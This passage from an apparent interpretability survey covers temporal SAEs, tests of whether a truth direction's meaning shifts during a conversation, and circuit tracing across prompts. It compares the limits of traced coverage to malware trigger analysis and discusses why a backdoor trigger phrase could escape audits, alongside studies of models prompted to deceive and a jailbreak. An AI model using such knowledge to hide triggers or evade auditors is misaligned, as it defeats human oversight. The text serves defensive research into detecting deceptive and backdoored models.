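*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sparse autoencoder but changes how it is trained. It reserves a fifth of the features for high-level content and adds a term to the training objective that favours similar values for these features at neighbouring tokens and different values in other texts. On Gemma-2-2B, the features changed less abruptly than those of a comparable sparse autoencoder, and the reconstruction was just as good. When the researchers joined unrelated passages, different features became active in each, although a few stayed active into the next passage, perhaps because the model still held some of the earlier context.

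Smoothness here is partly a product of the training, so it isn't evidence that the model's own concepts are stable. If a direction reversed its meaning during a conversation, a smooth feature could stay active throughout with the wrong label. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also notes that conceptual features often become active at scattered tokens. The method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is more flexible because it learns a separate timescale for each feature. The paper found that a feature's past activations mostly continue to contribute along the same direction, which is mild evidence for stability, at least between nearby tokens.

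Anthropic's June 2026 research update presents preliminary work on turn-averaged dictionaries. The team averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trains an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answers 95. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

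A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. They were less useful for identifying a turn among ten candidates, with 74 percent correct compared with 95 percent for ordinary features, which often capture particular phrases. Such a dictionary makes a long transcript much easier to survey and could help an analyst notice the turn at which a role changes. But its labels still come from other conversations and could fail in the same way as a factuality direction.

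### Telling a moved meaning from a badly chosen direction

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Before a conversation, right answers have the activation $(3,1)$ and wrong ones $(-3,-1)$. A regression with the usual penalty on large weights yields the direction $(3,1)$, which gives right answers a score of $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$ and wrong ones −10. After the conversation, right answers have $(-3,1)$ and wrong ones $(3,-1)$. The same direction now gives right answers −8 and wrong ones 8, so its meaning has inverted. The direction $(0,1)$ would have given right answers 1 and wrong ones −1 at both times, but the regression put more weight on the first coordinate because it was larger.

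Suppose instead that right answers move to $(-3,-1)$ and wrong ones to $(3,1)$. Any direction that ranked them correctly before the conversation will rank them wrongly afterwards. The meaning has changed only in this case, so we can test for a change by checking whether any single direction ranks the answers correctly both before and after the conversation.

Researchers could apply it to the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues used. They would gather contexts in which the possible meanings disagree, including opposite day, a sincere but mistaken speaker, and a model that repeats its own earlier error. They would fit one direction to all of these contexts, at early and late turns, using the truth as the label, and then use that direction unchanged to score questions and conversations left out of the fitting. Leaving some out is essential because, with thousands of dimensions, some direction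 will separate a few dozen questions by chance.

If the frozen direction works both early and late in the conversation, the original one was badly chosen. If it doesn't, the researchers would fit separate directions for early and late turns, using equal amounts of data. The meaning has moved to a different direction if each works on new questions from its own period but fails on questions from the other. If the late direction fails even in its own period, the truth about that topic can no longer be read in this way, and neither explanation applies.

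Separate fits can mislead when the contexts are too uniform. Jayabahu also tested Llama-3.1-8B on 14 variants of a prompt that told it to deceive rivals. Directions fitted afresh on each variant's ally conversations scored between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals, while a single frozen direction scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant where the fresh direction scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986, although both were perfect with allies. Freezing isn't always better, since a direction frozen on the game with a stated bit fell to 0.282 when Gemma had to infer the bit, while fresh directions reached 1.000.

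Even if a direction passes, the model might not use it. When Jayabahu steered the lying Gemma along the direction that had scored 1.000, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. To explain behaviour with such a direction, researchers would also have to steer along it early and late in a conversation and check that the effect is the same both times.

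## What traced runs reveal about runs that were not traced

A trace shows only the path that the program took, so what an analyst learns from it may not hold for other runs. This is called the coverage problem. For example, the Michelangelo virus delivers its payload only on 6 March, so a trace recorded on 5 March would contain every instruction that ran but no sign of the payload. Similarly, a direction that works in ten conversations with a language model may fail in the eleventh. The model can behave differently on prompts that no one has tested, and there are far more possible prompts than dates in a year.

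### Exploring several paths from saved snapshots

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that follows both sides of a program's branches. It uses taint tracking to mark inputs such as the current time, file contents and network data. When the program reaches a branch that depends on marked data, the tool saves a snapshot of the program's memory and lets the run continue. When the program is about to exit, the tool restores the snapshot, changes the input so that the branch goes the other way, and runs the program from there.

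Suppose a program prints "ok" only if its input $x$ is greater than 0 and less than 2, and in the analyst's run $x$ is 2. The program passes the first test, fails the second and exits. The tool returns to the second test and looks for a whole number that satisfies both conditions. It finds 1, which makes the program print "ok". It then returns to the first test and tries a value that fails it, such as 0. These three paths cover everything the program can do, although a 32-bit $x$ has more than four billion possible values.

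The program may have copied $x$ or calculated other values from it, so the tool has to update all these values together. It does this by recording how they are related as linear equations. It can't record operations such as table lookups or hash functions this way, so it skips branches that depend on them.

Moser and colleagues tried the tool on 308 pieces of malware from an antivirus company. Of these, 172 made decisions based on marked input. The extra paths increased code coverage by more than 10 percent in 151 of them, and more than tripled it in 43. The largest increase, over 3,400 percent, came from a worm that delivered its payload only if its file name contained "upu.exe". In an ordinary sandbox, where the file had some other name, nearly all of the worm's code would not have run.

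The main obstacle is the number of paths. A program with 30 independent branches has $2^{30}$ paths, about a billion. Restoring a snapshot took 4 milliseconds on average, so restoring one for every path would take about 50 days, not counting the time to run the code. Moser and colleagues stopped each analysis after 100 seconds, when 42 percent of the samples still had unexplored paths.

### Solving for the input that triggers a behaviour

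Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2008), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, use symbolic execution, which treats an input as an unknown in an equation. Their tool, MineSweeper, runs a program without fixing the date, for example, and collects the conditions that the date must meet for the program to take a particular path. A separate program, the solver, then looks for a date that meets them all. In one of their examples, a worm attacks only if

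$$\text{month} = 11 \;\wedge\; \text{day} = 9 \;\wedge\; \text{hour} = 10 \;\wedge\; \text{minute} = 6$$

Someone trying every combination might need more than half a million runs. The solver can read the answer from the formula.

MineSweeper found all the known triggers in four real programs:

| Program | Triggering input | Branches that depend on it | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSky (worm) | Date and time | 6 | 9 minutes |
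| MyDoom (worm) | Date and time | 11 | 28 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN (attack tool) | Network commands | 14 | 21 minutes |

MineSweeper determined, for instance, that NetSky would attack between 6 and 9 a.m. on 26 February 2004. Both worms were packed, but this didn't matter because MineSweeper analyses the program as it runs. The formulas stayed short because at most about 0.005 percent of the executed instructions depended on the trigger, and MineSweeper ran the rest normally.

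The keylogger searches the window title for a keyword one character at a time, and MineSweeper made very slow progress through the resulting branches until the researchers gave it a summary of what the search function does. A hash would be a more serious problem, because if a program attacks only when the SHA-1 hash of its input equals a stored value, the solver may never find that input. MineSweeper could still follow the path to see what the attack code does, but the analyst wouldn't know whether any input leads there.

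### A trigger without a branch

Suppose a program exits unless its 32-bit input equals 5,384. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, but the right one is written in the comparison, so a solver finds it immediately. Now suppose a language model misbehaves only after a particular phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of candidates is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

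Searching at a million phrases per second would take about 10 billion years. A solver has no obvious shortcut, because the phrase, like any other, affects the output through many small changes to the activations, and no instruction compares it with a stored copy.

A formula for a whole transformer would be much harder to manage than MineSweeper's formulas, which were manageable because so few instructions depended on the trigger. Nearly everything a transformer computes depends on its prompt. Some networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Each of these neurons resembles a branch with two sides, and just 100 of them can combine in up to $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. Softmax doesn't divide into sides like this.

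An analyst can easily save the key-value cache at any token, continue with a different token, and return to the saved cache as often as necessary, but lacks a way to choose which tokens to try. In the program that prints "ok", every value of $x$ from 2 upwards takes the same path, so tracing one of them is as good as tracing them all. The branches sort the inputs into classes, and the analyst needs to trace only one input from each. I think the existence of such classes matters most to whether traces of a language model generalise. A transformer has no branches to define them, but its prompts might fall into classes anyway, and researchers can look for these by comparing traces.

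### One task, several circuits

The best evidence comes from indirect object identification, a common test of methods for finding circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of looking for one circuit that fits them all.

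Their method, ACC++, explains why each head attended where it did. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to write the matrix behind a head's attention scores as a sum of paired directions:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The residual vector $x_i$ at the attending position is the sum of the outputs $o_c$ of earlier components, so the score for attending to position $j$ is

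$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{c,k} (o_c \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term is a candidate signal from one earlier component along one direction. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to position $j$ and removes them in that order until this attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit. ACC++ breaks down $x_j$ in the same way, then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads in the circuit.

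Suppose a head's scores for "Mary" and "John" are 5 and 3, so "Mary" gets 88 percent of the attention the two names receive. One signal contributes 3 to Mary's score only, another contributes 2 to both scores, and a third contributes 1 to John's. Removing the second signal leaves the attention split unchanged, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. Removing the first leaves scores of 2 and 3 and reduces Mary's share to 27 percent, so that signal explains why the head attends mostly to "Mary".

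ACC++ does all of this with activations from a single run. It doesn't need a transcoder, patched runs or a second prompt for comparison, so tracing many prompts is practical. It also gives much smaller circuits than an earlier version that approximated the softmax. In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit for this task shrank from 7,086 connections to 215. But ACC++ can't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

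Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. They defined the distance between two circuits as the fraction of their combined connections that appear in only one of them. If two circuits have 150 connections each and share 100, they have 200 distinct connections in total, and 100 of those appear in only one circuit, so the distance is 0.5.

GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that depended on the wording. So neither model seems to have a single circuit for the task, and an analyst could not have guessed from one model which prompt changes would matter in the other.

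The two groups in GPT-2 share many parts, including a late head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. How this head finds the name depends on whether the recipient comes first or second. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the late head used this signal to find the name. When the recipient came first, this signal was no use, and the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Someone who traced only one order would be right about which head copies the name in the other order, but wrong about why it attends to the name.

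These descriptions of signals are only suggestive. When tested, the descriptions fitted the signals' strongest examples better than random text for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2, 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma.

The same pattern appeared across languages. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same components in every language, but the signals between them often differed. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with measures of how far apart the languages are in syntax ($r = 0.83$) and ancestry ($r = 0.88$). Four languages give only six pairs, so these figures could easily change with more data.

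Some of the variation between circuits may come from the tracing method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study of another method, EAP-IG, which found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. But random errors wouldn't divide GPT-2's circuits so neatly by name order, so I take those two groups to be real.

The study is therefore encouraging about the kinds of prompts that someone has already traced. In GPT-2, one trace from each group would describe much of what happens on all 15 wordings. But a group of similar traces doesn't provide the guarantee that a branch does. All the prompts came from templates, and Franco and colleagues traced only those that the model answered correctly. A prompt that triggers a backdoor might belong to a group that nobody has traced.

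### Connections that hold for every prompt

Comparing traces is one way to generalise from them. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that don't depend on the prompt. In their attribution graphs, part of the influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ travels directly through the residual stream. Its size is the activation of $s$ times a fixed number, the global weight:

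$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The sum runs over the layers between $s$ and $t$.

A complete table of the weights between features would be close to a listing of the program. But these weights, like a model's own, contain interference, and some of the largest connect features that are never active together. In one 18-layer model, a feature for naming a game had many of its strongest connections to concepts unrelated to games.

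Ameisen and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how often features are active together. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text, the corrected weight is

$$T_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose one feature has a global weight of 5 to the target but is never active with it. Its corrected weight is 0, as it should be. A second feature has a global weight of 1 but always has an activation of 2 when the target is active, so its corrected weight is 2. A third has a global weight of −5 and switches the target off whenever it is active. Because it is never active with the target, its corrected weight is also 0, even though it may be the most important of the three.

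The correction made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles suppression badly and can rank a connection highly even when the global weight is tiny. The correction also brings back the coverage problem. If two features are active together only after a backdoor's trigger, and the sample doesn't contain the trigger, their connection will look like interference.

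The paths in the graph for 36 + 59 turned out to be examples of a more general scheme for addition. Researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". But addition of small numbers is unusual because researchers can run every case.

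Global weights also leave out everything that attention carries from one token to another, including whatever the examples in "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" contribute at the last arrow. They are therefore least informative about computation that context sets up at run time.

### Combining many graphs

Another approach is to make many attribution graphs and look for what they have in common. This is hard because the same step may involve different features in each graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by splitting concepts more finely. To work around this, the researchers grouped related features by hand, which is slow.

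Language models can now do some of the sorting. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model feature descriptions and asked it to group the features. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text and had a model pick out interesting ones for people to examine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by what influences them and what they influence. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful advice, and could use those groups to steer the model.

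*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of one fact. If $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ on phrasing $p$, its combined score over $m$ phrasings is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has a combined score of 1 whether $\rho$ is $\tfrac12$ or 2. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest has a combined score of 0.25 with $\rho = \tfrac12$ and 2 with $\rho = 2$. The recurring feature therefore ranks higher with $\rho = \tfrac12$ but lower with $\rho = 2$. The choice of $\rho$ matters because the first feature may belong to a general mechanism, while the second may belong to a circuit that the model uses for only one phrasing. *Circuit-Diff* also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This could remove part of the explanation, given how differently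 GPT-2 handles the two orders of names.

With automation, researchers can study thousands of runs instead of dozens, but a combined graph still describes only the runs that went into it. Adversarial parameter decomposition may provide a better basis for combining explanations, because the parts it finds stay the same from prompt to prompt and have to withstand a search for failures.

### What no method can guarantee

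For malware, no tool can solve the coverage problem completely. PolyUnpack came with a proof that unpacking is undecidable, and Brumley and colleagues point out that a similar proof applies to triggers. An attack added to the end of any program runs only if the original program finishes, so a tool that could always tell whether the attack can run would solve the halting problem.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, because it requires programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limited context, so it computes each token in a bounded number of steps and can receive only finitely many prompts. An analyst could in principle check them all, but even a small model has far too many. If a model can also use tools to store and retrieve unlimited amounts of text, the whole system is no longer bounded, and the halting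 problem applies again.

For a finite network, a more relevant question is how quickly the work grows with the network's size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many circuit-finding problems are infeasible in the worst case even for simple networks, and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) gives a similar result for finding a small set of input variables that is enough to settle a network's decision with high probability. This problem is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that contains NP, and no reasonable approximation algorithm for it can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

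The assumptions behind such results need checking now. Some hardness results rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any claim that relied on this hypothesis to show that finding a circuit takes exponential time has lost its support. Results that assume only that P and NP differ, like the one from 2019, are unaffected, because whether P and NP differ is still an open question. The refutation may also make little practical difference. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would disprove the hypothesis but still need about $10^{30}$ steps for 10,000 variables.

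The networks people train may be easier to analyse than worst-case results suggest. MineSweeper's solver handles a type of problem that is intractable in the worst case, yet it took only about 13 percent of the running time on average. Its formulas came from real malware, which rarely resembles the worst case. Nobody knows whether trained language models are also usually easier to analyse than the worst case.

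A more limited proof can cover only the inputs near chosen examples, including inputs nobody has run. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect a network and a proposed circuit to the same input, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount for any input within a set distance of the examples. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that researchers had checked only on samples.

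They also show that the difficulty depends on how small the circuit has to be. Suppose three parts of a network compute $y$, $x$ and $x$, each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x$ cancel, so the output always equals $y$, and the part that computes $y$ is enough by itself. But removing any one part would change the output for some inputs, so a method that removes one part at a time would keep all three. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed takes up to about a million checks. Guaranteeing only that the circuit has at least one part that can't be removed takes about ten. Finding the smallest circuit could mean considering $2^{1000}$ combinations.

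Each of these checks takes a lot of computation, and the image models were small. Images also suit the method better than text does. A slightly altered image is still an image, so a proof about everything near one photograph covers many other photographs that someone might take. Replacing a word in a prompt moves its embedding a long way, and most of the points in between don't correspond to any word. A proof that covers every point near "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" might therefore not cover any other prompt.
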